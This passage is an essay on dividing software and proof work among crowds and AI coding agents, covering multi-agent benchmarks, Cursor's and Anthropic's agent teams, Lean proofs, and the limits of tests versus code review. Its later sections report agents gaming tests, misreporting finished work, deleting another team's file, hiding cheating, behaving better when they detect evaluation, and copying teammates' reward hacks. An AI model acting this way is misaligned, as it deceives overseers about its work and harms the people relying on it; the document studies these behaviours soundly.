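A stranger can write almost any piece of code without seeing the rest of the program if the specification is detailed enough, so this is not a sufficient test of which work can be handed out in small pieces. At NTT, the crowd successfully wrote interdependent backend functions because the engineer had worked out the dependencies and put the tasks in order. If the requirements had changed, the engineer would have had to work through the dependencies again.

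Parnas's argument suggests a stricter test, under which a piece is separable if the likely changes to it can be made without changing other pieces. To apply the test, a team would list the changes it expects over the next year or so and work out which pieces each one would affect. Bob's to-do service shows that the results can differ from piece to piece even within one small program.

| Likely change | What else would have to change |
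|---|---|
| Checking for empty inputs more efficiently | Nothing outside the function that does it |
| Moving the items to a different database | The ready-made storage commands, but no endpoints |
| Storing due dates in a new format | Every function that reads or writes a date |
| Letting users give each item a priority | The data type, several endpoints and Bob's half of the app |

The whole service is easier to separate from Bob's app than its endpoints are from each other. The app depends on what the service accepts and returns but not on how it works inside, so the crowd could reorganise all the service's functions without affecting Bob. A single endpoint is a convenient amount of code to hand out, but the endpoints share the format of a to-do item, so adding a priority would affect several of them at once.

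A reviewer has to check every part of the program that a change might affect. If the change stays inside one piece, the reviewer can judge it from that piece and a clear statement of what the rest of the program relies on. But when a change affects five pieces, a reviewer who is shown only one of them has less to read and could miss problems in the other four.

When a piece fails the test, a team can keep the connected code together and give it to one person, as NTT did with its stores and persistence code. It can also redraw the boundaries to put the shared decision in its own piece, as Parnas did with line storage. That makes the remaining work easier to hand out, but someone who understands the whole program has to redraw the boundaries first. Writing a longer specification is a poor substitute because every piece still depends on the decision it describes.

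The test relies on people guessing correctly which changes are likely. NTT's engineers had five years of experience with the old application. The leader of the ambulance project learned only from trials that serious injuries needed a different design, so a list of likely changes made in the first week would have missed it. A team with an existing program can at least check its guesses against the history of its codebase. If two files have often changed in the same pull request, they probably aren't separable, even if the design diagram separates them.

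Some requirements don't belong to any one piece. An application can be too slow even though each function is reasonably fast, and a security gap can arise when two functions each rely on the other to check a user's permission. In their paper on the NTT project, Saito and colleagues left open how microtasks might handle performance and other concerns that affect a whole program. They also followed the project only until it was ready for users to try, so nobody knows how many of its 50 pieces could later be changed without changing the others.

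## Do AI agents sharing a codebase fail in the same ways?

Many of the crowd systems' limits came from relying on temporary contributors, who had little time to learn a codebase and no strong reason to stay. Coding agents avoid most of these limits. An agent doesn't need a leaderboard to motivate it, and it can search a whole repository (the stored files of a project and their history) before it changes a line. Searching first should prevent several of the crowds' failures. For example, an agent that needs a date check can look for an existing one, and an agent that adds an input to a function can find and update every caller.

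Other limits came from the work itself. A vague sentence in a specification is vague to any reader. If ten functions depend on the format of a date, someone has to choose one format for all ten. Reading the repository helps only once that choice is in the code, so an agent can't see a choice that another worker is making at the same moment in a separate copy. This happens all the time when agents work in parallel.

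### Two agents and two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents this problem, using 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task asked for two features that could exist together, which the researchers confirmed by writing a combined solution that passed every test. But in 77% of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflicted, so two agents that didn't coordinate would probably write conflicting code.

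Each agent got the description of one feature and its own copy of the repository. It could read all the existing code and message its partner at any time, but it couldn't see its partner's edits. When both had finished or used up their 100 actions, a program merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent doing all the work. (The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 30%, presumably because it includes weaker models that did badly in both conditions.)

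The messages made no significant difference to the success rate, although some agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. They did help agents avoid editing the same lines. When one agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29% of pairs produced conflicting edits, compared with 52% otherwise. But edits that merge cleanly can still fail to work together. In one case, the agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so the merged program failed. CrowdCode's locks also prevented conflicting edits without ensuring that the pieces of code worked together.

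Crowd workers often didn't ask a question because they didn't realise there was one, but the agents mostly failed in other ways. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed attempts by hand and found that in 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as though it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code contained no such check. The remaining 26% were plain failures to communicate, such as an unanswered question.

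Khatua and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training makes models discount claims they can't verify, including what a partner agent tells them about a copy of the code they can't open. The pairs that succeeded tended to write what was in effect a small specification for each other before starting, with commitments specific enough to rely on, such as exact line ranges, that both agents confirmed.

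Two aspects of the experiment's design make the result look worse than it might be in practice. The researchers deliberately chose features that were likely to conflict, which a sensible manager would give to the same agent. The single agent also had both feature descriptions, while each member of a pair had only one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using two agents from the effect of hiding half the specification from each of them.

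Khatua and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, which they expect to get more done as members are added, but their experiment included no human teams. In the hour-long sessions that Lee and colleagues observed, small groups of programmers did not clearly outperform individuals.

The success rate fell as more agents were added. On a subset of 46 tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three 46.5% and four 30.0%. Part of that drop may reflect a larger job, if each extra agent brought another feature that had to work. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, the rate for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four, well above the actual figures.

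GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models are much better programmers. On a benchmark that tests whether the maintainers of open-source projects would accept a model's code, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, compared with 32.4% for its predecessor, according to 凤凰网's *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026). But being better at programming alone doesn't guarantee that a model will cooperate well. In CooperBench, the models that did best alone also had the largest drop in performance when they had to cooperate.

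### The coordination schemes that Cursor dropped

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried to coordinate far larger groups, running hundreds of agents on a single project. Fortune (2026) covered the experiment in January. Lin's account of it, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, has few measurements and comes from a company that sells coding agents, but Lin is unusually frank about what didn't work.

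Cursor's first arrangement resembled a crowd in that all agents had equal status. Each looked at a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and locked it. Some agents held locks too long or never released them, and others changed the file without taking a lock. CrowdCode had avoided this by having its software control the locks and take back overdue tasks. But even when Cursor's locks worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three.

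Cursor then let agents read the shared file freely and rejected an agent's update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. No agent took responsibility for making the whole project work, and it went for long periods without progress.

The crowd in the to-do trial had also picked the easy behaviors first. At least part of the reason hard tasks stay undone may be that workers can choose any task and nobody is responsible for the result. Tiredness, the time limit or the points system could also have influenced the crowd, but Cursor's agents didn't get tired and had no points to earn.

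The third arrangement was a hierarchy in which planner agents explored the codebase, created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker agent finished one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each round, a judge agent decided whether to continue. This is close to what NTT did, except that agents replaced both the software engineer and the crowd. According to Lin, the hierarchy solved most of the coordination problems, but the agents still needed a fresh start from time to time because they drifted off the task.

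Cursor removed an integrator role that was supposed to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers' changes. The integrator caused more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Human reviewers at software companies are in much the same position. Lin doesn't report how many more defects got through without the integrator, so Cursor's experience shows that a single checkpoint can slow down hundreds of agents, but not that a project can safely do without it.

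The agents wrote a web browser of over a million lines in close to a week, with hundreds of them adding to the same code and few conflicts. In another project, they spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own editor from one framework for building screens to another. That change added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. It passed the automatic tests, but Lin acknowledged that it still needed careful review. Dividing the writing among agents had not made the result easier to read. At 265 lines an hour, the fastest rate in the crowd trials, one person would need about 1,000 hours to read just the added lines.

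### Sixteen agents and one Linux kernel

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. He managed without planners, at least at first, because the tests divided the work. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

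Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second agent choose a different one. The agents' changes often conflicted when merged, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts.

C compilers have large existing test suites, made up of small programs that a compiler should handle correctly. While hundreds of these tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one and fix whatever was wrong. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program and worked on getting it to compile.

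Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It consists of thousands of files, but the only test was whether the finished kernel worked. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more use than one.

Carlini divided the job with the help of GCC, an established compiler that already handled the kernel correctly:

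1. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly.
3. If the kernel failed, the test program switched some of those files back to GCC, to narrow down which ones had caused the failure.

Because each agent now had a different selection of files, they found different bugs and could fix them in parallel.

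GCC did the job that stubs did in CrowdMicroservices, but it supplied compiled code that was known to work instead of a worker's guess. An agent could therefore test its part in a complete, working kernel. The files still weren't fully independent, because some pairs failed together even though each file worked separately, and the project needed a further search to find them.

Most teams don't have a finished, correct version of the program they are trying to write, so they need another way to tell which piece is at fault when the program fails.

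The agents also repeated two other failures from the crowd trials. They often rewrote functions that already existed, although they had access to all the code, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. So the crowds' restricted view can't have been the only cause of duplication. A worker who can search for a function may not think to look, or may not recognise what it finds. The agents also kept breaking features that already worked. Carlini added stricter automatic tests for every change, but new features and fixes were still breaking existing ones when the compiler approached the limit of what the model could do.

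Like crowd workers, the agents had to be onboarded. Each of the nearly 2,000 sessions began with no memory of the previous ones, so the agent had to find its way around the project, and Carlini had the agents keep detailed notes for their successors. The agents also left as abruptly as crowd workers do. When an agent's session ends, the person who submitted its code has to answer for it, and Newman and colleagues list poor stewardship by these submitters among the things that make AI-written code harder to review.

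The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, though it relied on GCC for one early stage on ordinary PCs and the code it produced ran slowly. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Carlini had given earlier models the same project, and the compiler written by Opus 4.5, the version immediately before, couldn't compile any large program. The limits reported here therefore apply to one model in early 2026 and may already be out of date.

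### Why proofs divide so well

The largest and most recent projects by teams of agents are mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians first proved in 1995. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run two months later with far more agents. In between, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages that lists every basic building block of a certain kind of symmetry.

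| | Fermat, September | Simple groups, October | Fermat, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days | 28.7 hours |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million | About a seventh of September's |
| What people supplied | The final theorem to prove, and occasional priorities | A plan with 108 milestones, and direction throughout | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch, definitions and 47 results from the September proof |

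After some early success, the agents in the September project lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose software eventually solved the problem. The agents ran on one of the strongest models available at the time and wrote in an unambiguous language, but they had the same trouble as a crowd.

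Anthropic then moved them to that software, called Prove2Me. It kept a shared map of every statement that needed proving and the smaller statements each one depended on. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could check the map to see which were ready to work on. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so agents could search for results to reuse. CrowdCode had handled functions in much the same way.

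The important difference is that the pieces are separated by exact statements, which Lean checks. Suppose one agent has to prove that multiplying any whole number by the next one gives an even number, and another agent needs this fact for its own proof. The second agent only has to know the statement. Lean checks that the first agent's proof establishes exactly that statement and that the second agent uses it correctly. If the first agent later replaces its proof with a different one, nobody else needs to change anything.

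Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the September run, counts 29,511 theorems in the finished proof and about 533,000 smaller supporting results inside individual proof files. Agents working on other theorems could ignore all the supporting results, which is an almost perfect form of the information hiding Parnas recommended.

Unlike the descriptions in CrowdMicroservices, a Lean statement has to define every term it uses and cover every case it claims to. An agent can also build on a statement that nobody has proved yet, much as Jon used a stub for the date check. But Jon's stub covered only one date, while an unproved Lean statement covers all cases. Whoever proves it has to prove exactly what the other agents assumed.

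A statement can still be false, in which case nobody can prove it and everything built on it is wasted. In the September run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. People can also review the boundary between pieces before anyone fills them in. Axiom asks contributors to *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a library based on a large mathematics textbook, to submit the exact statement they intend to prove and get a maintainer's approval before they begin.

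Exact boundaries also allow very large pieces. Axiom's agents divided their proof into about 380 tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), which averages over 100,000 lines per task. Lean checks a long proof as strictly as a short one, so the agents didn't need to keep the pieces short enough for a person to read.

### What exact statements leave unsolved

You can't tell from an exact statement how hard it will be to prove, because the proof may depend on theorems that the statement doesn't mention. On the fourth day of the September run, one agent estimated that a certain result would take a few days. Another agent then noticed that proving it would require one of the deepest theorems in the project, which the agents' plan estimated would take months.

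Plans can also be wrong. Axiom's agents worked from published mathematics and found 34 places where they had to depart noticeably from it. In the most serious case, a published argument failed and the proof needed a different approach. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show that the first plan given to the agents drew on 139 papers and books. Their page for the finished proof lists 715. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the agents needed a lot of material nobody had planned for.

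Changes to something that everyone shares are still hard to make in parallel. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system that researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere used to put part of the same classification into Lean. One of its proofs contained 30,298 statements with 186,187 links between them, or about six links per statement. FormaTheoria ran independent tasks at the same time, but made any change that might affect the whole proof one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence, which is useful but modest for work with such exact boundaries.

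The proofs also show that correct pieces don't necessarily make a well-organised whole. Most of the September proof was not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, Lean's main community library. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization in principle but warns that doing it poorly would probably cause lasting damage.

The November run suggests that newer models need less help to coordinate. Its 1,000 agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a general-purpose database instead of Prove2Me. One lead agent divided up the work and the other 999 carried it out. The agents used a third as many output tokens (units of text a model produces) as the September agents. But they ran on a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof and 59 intermediate goals on the way to the theorem, so someone had already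 made the first and perhaps the hardest division of the problem.

Ordinary software rarely has boundaries like these. Some functions are easy to specify fully, such as one that sorts a list, which must return the same items in the right order. It is much harder to specify what a to-do app should show a user who has missed three deadlines, and the client may not know until someone has tried the app.

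### One agent or many?

If two features change the same code, the evidence favors giving both to one agent. In CooperBench, the only controlled comparison among these projects, a single agent succeeded about twice as often as a pair. One agent can read both descriptions, choose a single design, and notice when the second feature breaks the first, without sending messages or relying on a partner to do what it said it would.

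A single agent takes longer, however, and can keep track of only so much. DAPLab considers the Fermat proof too large and interconnected for any one agent. When Cursor's researchers had one agent try to build the whole browser, the task overwhelmed it, according to *Towards self-driving codebases*, Plushcap's brief summary of a later Cursor post. Projects of that size realistically need many agents, so the choice is between ways of organising them. What those agents should pass on to one another is still an open question, and *Prove2Me* (Chen, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the proof software, lists sharing lessons and context between agents as future work.

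Splitting work into many small tasks works well when something outside the agents can determine whether each piece is right. Carlini's agents worked efficiently in parallel while they had hundreds of separate tests, stopped making progress when they had one large test, and started again once GCC made it possible to test files separately. Lean checks each statement in a proof separately. In CooperBench, the agents had to agree on how their features would fit together, and the researchers ran their tests only after the agents had finished. The projects differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that the checks made the difference, but that is the most plausible explanation.

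This evidence doesn't show how agents handle the problem that caused so much rework in the crowds, where two workers read the same vague description differently. CooperBench used carefully written descriptions, the compiler had established test suites, and Lean requires precise statements. Agents running on the same model might well read a vague phrase the same way. That would prevent clashes, but an agent checking another agent's work could then make the same misreading, just as Alice's test contained the same mistake as her code.

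The crowd systems needed small tasks because people were writing the code. Agents need them less and less, since each generation of models can handle a larger job alone, but human reviewers can't read any faster than before. A team could therefore let one agent write several connected functions together, with the whole design in view, and then divide the result into smaller pieces for human reviewers.

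## Can passing tests replace reading the code?

How much a passing test shows about a piece of code depends on what the test checks. If tests could show that the code was right, nobody would need to read it, which would save reviewers far more time than making the pieces smaller.

Suppose Bob's to-do app now has many users, and a coding agent writes the endpoint that returns one user's tasks. The specification is "Return the user's unfinished tasks, earliest due date first." The agent also writes three unit tests:

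- Save two unfinished tasks and one finished task for a user called Ann, request Ann's tasks, and check that only the unfinished ones come back.
- Save one task due on Friday and one due on Tuesday, and check that Tuesday's comes first.
- Request Ann's tasks before saving any, and check that the list is empty.

All three tests pass, but the code fetches every user's unfinished tasks. The tests miss this because none of them creates a second user, and the testing software empties the practice database after each test, as it did in CrowdMicroservices. Once a second user, Ben, joins the app, Ann will see his unfinished tasks too.

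Many teams measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Here the coverage is 100%, because the mistake is a condition that the agent never wrote. An integration test with only one user would miss it too. A human reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing, because the code receives a user's name and never uses it. (A simple tool that looks for unused inputs might notice as well.)

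A passed test proves that the code gave the expected answer for one input in one situation. People then assume that the code will behave sensibly in similar situations. This assumption is usually reasonable if the author was trying to do the job, but less so if the author was only trying to pass the tests.

### Who wrote the tests

Tests written by the code's author catch slips, where the code doesn't do what the author intended. They also help stop later changes from breaking the code. But an agent that forgot about other users when writing the endpoint will probably forget about them in the tests too, just as Alice repeated one misreading in both her code and her tests.

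Someone else working from the specification might think of adding Ben. CrowdCode used separate testers for this reason, which led to some rework when testers and programmers disagreed. But a second agent running on the same model may leave out the same case. If the programmer can see the tests while working, the code may end up handling little beyond the tested cases.

A team can prevent that by hiding the tests from the programmer. The crowd's to-do service passed only 27 of 34 hidden checks, which exposed defects that its own tests and reviews had missed. But hidden tests only cover the cases their author thought of. If every hidden test used only Ann's tasks, the faulty endpoint would pass them all. Hidden tests also become less hidden with use, because an agent learns something about them each time it is told which ones failed and tries again.

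Hidden tests can also reject good code, for example by requiring an error message that the specification never mentioned. OpenAI found this kind of problem in coding benchmarks built from open-source projects. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so those tests can reject a different solution that is also correct.

### Testing the tests

A team can check its tests with mutation testing, which means planting faults in the code and seeing whether any test fails. Suppose the agent had written the endpoint correctly, so that it selected Ann's tasks, removed the finished ones and sorted the rest. A mutation tool would make several copies of this code, each with one fault, and run the three tests on every copy.

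| Planted fault | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|
| Put the latest due date first | Yes |
| Include finished tasks | Yes |
| Include every user's tasks | No |

The tests catch two of the three faults, so their mutation score is 67%. The missed fault shows that the team should add a test that saves a task for Ben and checks that Ann's list doesn't include it.

A real tool might plant hundreds of faults. Some, such as deleting a step that sorts an already sorted list, won't change what the program does. No test can catch those, so someone has to look through the faults the tests missed before treating a low score as a problem.

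Mutation tools of this kind can only alter existing code, so they measure how thoroughly the tests check that code and can't show that something is missing. The agent's faulty endpoint had no condition about users to remove, so the same three tests would have caught both of the remaining faults and scored 100%.

Property-based testing can find this fault if someone states the right rule. The tester writes a rule that should always hold, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. For this endpoint, one rule is that every task in the list belongs to the user named in the request. The tool would fill the database with random users and tasks, request a list and check the rule, perhaps a thousand times. It would find the fault almost at once if it generated more than one user.

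That rule isn't enough, because an endpoint that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The tester also needs a rule that all of Ann's unfinished tasks appear in her list.

Tests with generated inputs are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a fault shows up for one random input in 1,000, 1,000 independent inputs have a 37% chance of missing it (0.999^1000). With 5,000 inputs, the chance falls below 1%. A fault that needs an unusual combination, such as a task due on 29 February for a user who has changed time zone, could go undetected through far more tests.

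Both rules would also allow another serious security fault. Suppose Ben logs in and requests Ann's tasks, and the endpoint returns them. Every task belongs to the user named in the request, so the rule holds, but Ben shouldn't be able to see Ann's tasks. To catch this, someone has to think of a rule about who is making the request. They also have to know whether this endpoint should enforce that rule or another part of the app already does, which a reviewer can't tell from the endpoint alone.

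### Code that passes but that maintainers reject

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with the judgement of people who maintain the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, a model gets a description of the problem and the codebase as it was before the original fix. The benchmark then checks the model's solution with tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before it and should still pass.

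For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests and decide whether they would merge them. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI. This matters because *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that some maintainers reject pull requests just for looking AI-written.

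The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this and still found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem, even though they had passed both sets of tests.

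The AI-written changes were probably small, since the original human fixes averaged about 17 lines. Each came with a description of the problem and tests that the model hadn't written. The proposal to split up agents' work would give a reviewer something similar, but passing the tests didn't reliably show that a change was ready to merge.

The tests rarely rejected a change that the maintainers would have accepted. METR found this on only one of the 27 problems in a small extra sample. Failing the tests was therefore much stronger evidence against a change than passing them was evidence for it.

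Maintainers are an imperfect standard, since they rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. METR's latest capability update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. De Icaza maintains the open-source library SwiftTerm and estimates that AI has a part in about 80% of its pull requests. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), de Icaza writes that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a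 newer test of whether maintainers would accept its code, which suggests that a gap remains, though that benchmark may also be harder.

Some problems come to light only after someone has decided that a change is good enough to merge. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If 10% of the human changes needed one, about 15% of the agents' changes would. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent that made the change, so they may not have taken people much time.

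### Agents that pass without doing the job

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by changing the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions are to sort Ann's tasks with the earliest due date first, a test might require the latest first. An agent that follows the instructions fails the test, so one that passes must have gone against them to do so. It might have edited the test, or written code that checks for the test's input and returns the expected answer. The strongest models of the time often passed.

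The security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for newer models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the 20 models tested.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
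| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model makes a large difference. But these aren't rates of cheating on unit tests, because Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the definition includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using.

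The low rates may also somewhat understate how often models misbehave at work, because a model that recognises a test of its behavior might behave better during it. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, who found that recent models are increasingly able to recognise such tests, often because the setting looks fake.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from real work and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. At that rate, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day could expect about 20 such cases daily. In one session from the study, an agent converting integration tests to a new format deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then announced that it had converted the tests. The code compiled and passed an automatic check for style and common mistakes, so a reviewer who looked only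 at those results and the agent's summary would have seen nothing wrong.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 22 models passed a set of security tasks 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. The stricter of two warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning. Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't reliable either. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on security tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Security tasks may invite more cheating than ordinary programming does, since they often involve finding a way around a restriction.

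Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents on six models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A team whose agents learn from one another's finished pieces may therefore need to remove rejected cheats from the shared record instead of only labeling them.

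### Should anyone still read the code?

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, has gone further than most in relying on automatic checks. One of its AI team's rules is that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, explains how the team arrived at its method. McCarthy believes that earlier models piled up errors in long projects until the program collapsed, but that from late 2024 models became good enough for such projects to improve as agents worked on them.

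Ordinary tests didn't work well enough for the team. Agents wrote code that just returned "true", which passed narrow tests but did nothing useful. They could also rewrite a test to match their code. So the team replaced many tests with scenarios, which describe how someone would use the software from start to finish. It often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase so the agents can't adapt their code to them. Another AI system judges the results, and the team measures what share of all attempts would probably satisfy a user.

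StrongDM's software has to work with services such as Slack and Google Docs, so the team also built working replicas of them. The team can use these to run thousands of scenarios an hour and to test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. StrongDM still expects people to decide what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter.

This is a serious attempt to fix the weaknesses of ordinary tests. A scenario with two users could catch the fault in Ann's list, and an agent that couldn't see the scenario would find it hard to cheat. But McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security incidents, so we can't tell how well the method works. An average satisfaction score could also hide a rare but serious failure. If one attempt in 1,000 shows Ann someone else's tasks and the rest are fine, the score is still 99.9%.

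Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises two further objections. A model that judges another model's work may share its blind spots and miss the same faults. And if code that nobody has read fails, it is unclear who is responsible. Contracts for such software still use warranty disclaimers written for code that people wrote and reviewed. The article stresses that StrongDM makes security software, where a subtle fault could let the wrong person in.

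Some researchers also think that agents can take over inspection from humans, as Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review*. Agarwal and colleagues analysed thousands of practitioners' posts, in which supporters of this view suggest that AI reviewers could inspect the code, or that an agent could check its own code before submitting it. Human reviewers don't set a high standard. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which the same reviewers approved more of the agents' code and commented less over time.

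But AI reviewers have weaknesses too. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed an important issue at least half the time, and 28% said that AI feedback was wrong at least half the time because it didn't account for relevant code or documentation outside the pull request. After relying on AI review, 46% worried at least half the time that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves. These are impressions from one company, and the survey didn't compare them with how often human reviewers miss things.

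By contrast, OWASP and Debian require human review of every pull request, according to Newman and colleagues, because of security concerns and the need for a human to take responsibility. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, and Debian is a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system.

The argument from responsibility would hold even if AI reviewers missed fewer bugs than people, because someone would still have to answer for the program when it failed. But requiring a human to approve every change doesn't ensure that the human understands it. A tired reviewer who approves 40 pull requests without reading them meets the requirement but adds very little safety.

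The two sides disagree more about whether people also need to read the code than about what people should decide. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they were putting more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem. StrongDM's engineers also deal with those questions, before the agents start work.

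Good hidden tests may well be enough for code that can do little harm and that a team can easily undo. The evidence doesn't support leaving code unread where a single missing condition could expose private data. Tests are poor at revealing missing conditions, and nobody has published figures showing that StrongDM's scenarios are much better at this.

### When a proof is enough

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities. At 265 lines an hour, the fastest rate in the crowd trials, one person would need about 64,000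 hours to read it, or roughly 32 years of full-time work.

Nobody has to read the proof, because Lean checks every step. People only need to confirm that the statement Lean checked really is the Riemann hypothesis, which means reading the statement and the definitions it uses, and that the checking is sound and the proof doesn't rely on any extra assumptions. The two communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

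People can prove things about ordinary programs in the same way, a practice called formal verification. An exact specification of Ann's endpoint would require the list to contain exactly the unfinished tasks that belong to the user in the request, in order of due date. A proof that the code meets this specification would cover every possible database, with any number of users, so it would rule out the fault that all three tests missed.

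It wouldn't stop Ben from requesting Ann's tasks, because the specification has no rule about who can request them. It also has no rule for where a task without a due date should go. The Riemann hypothesis is a complete statement of what mathematicians want to prove, but most software specifications omit much of what people want from the program. Clients change their minds, and some of what they want, such as a screen that is easy to understand, is hard to define exactly. A program also depends on databases, browsers and other companies' services, and a proof has to make assumptions about how they behave. For much everyday code, a complete specification might be nearly as long as the code and just as tiring to review.

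Formal verification has therefore worked best on software with a stable and exactly defined job. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C, met its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the original code requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found faults in every compiler, but CompCert's were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

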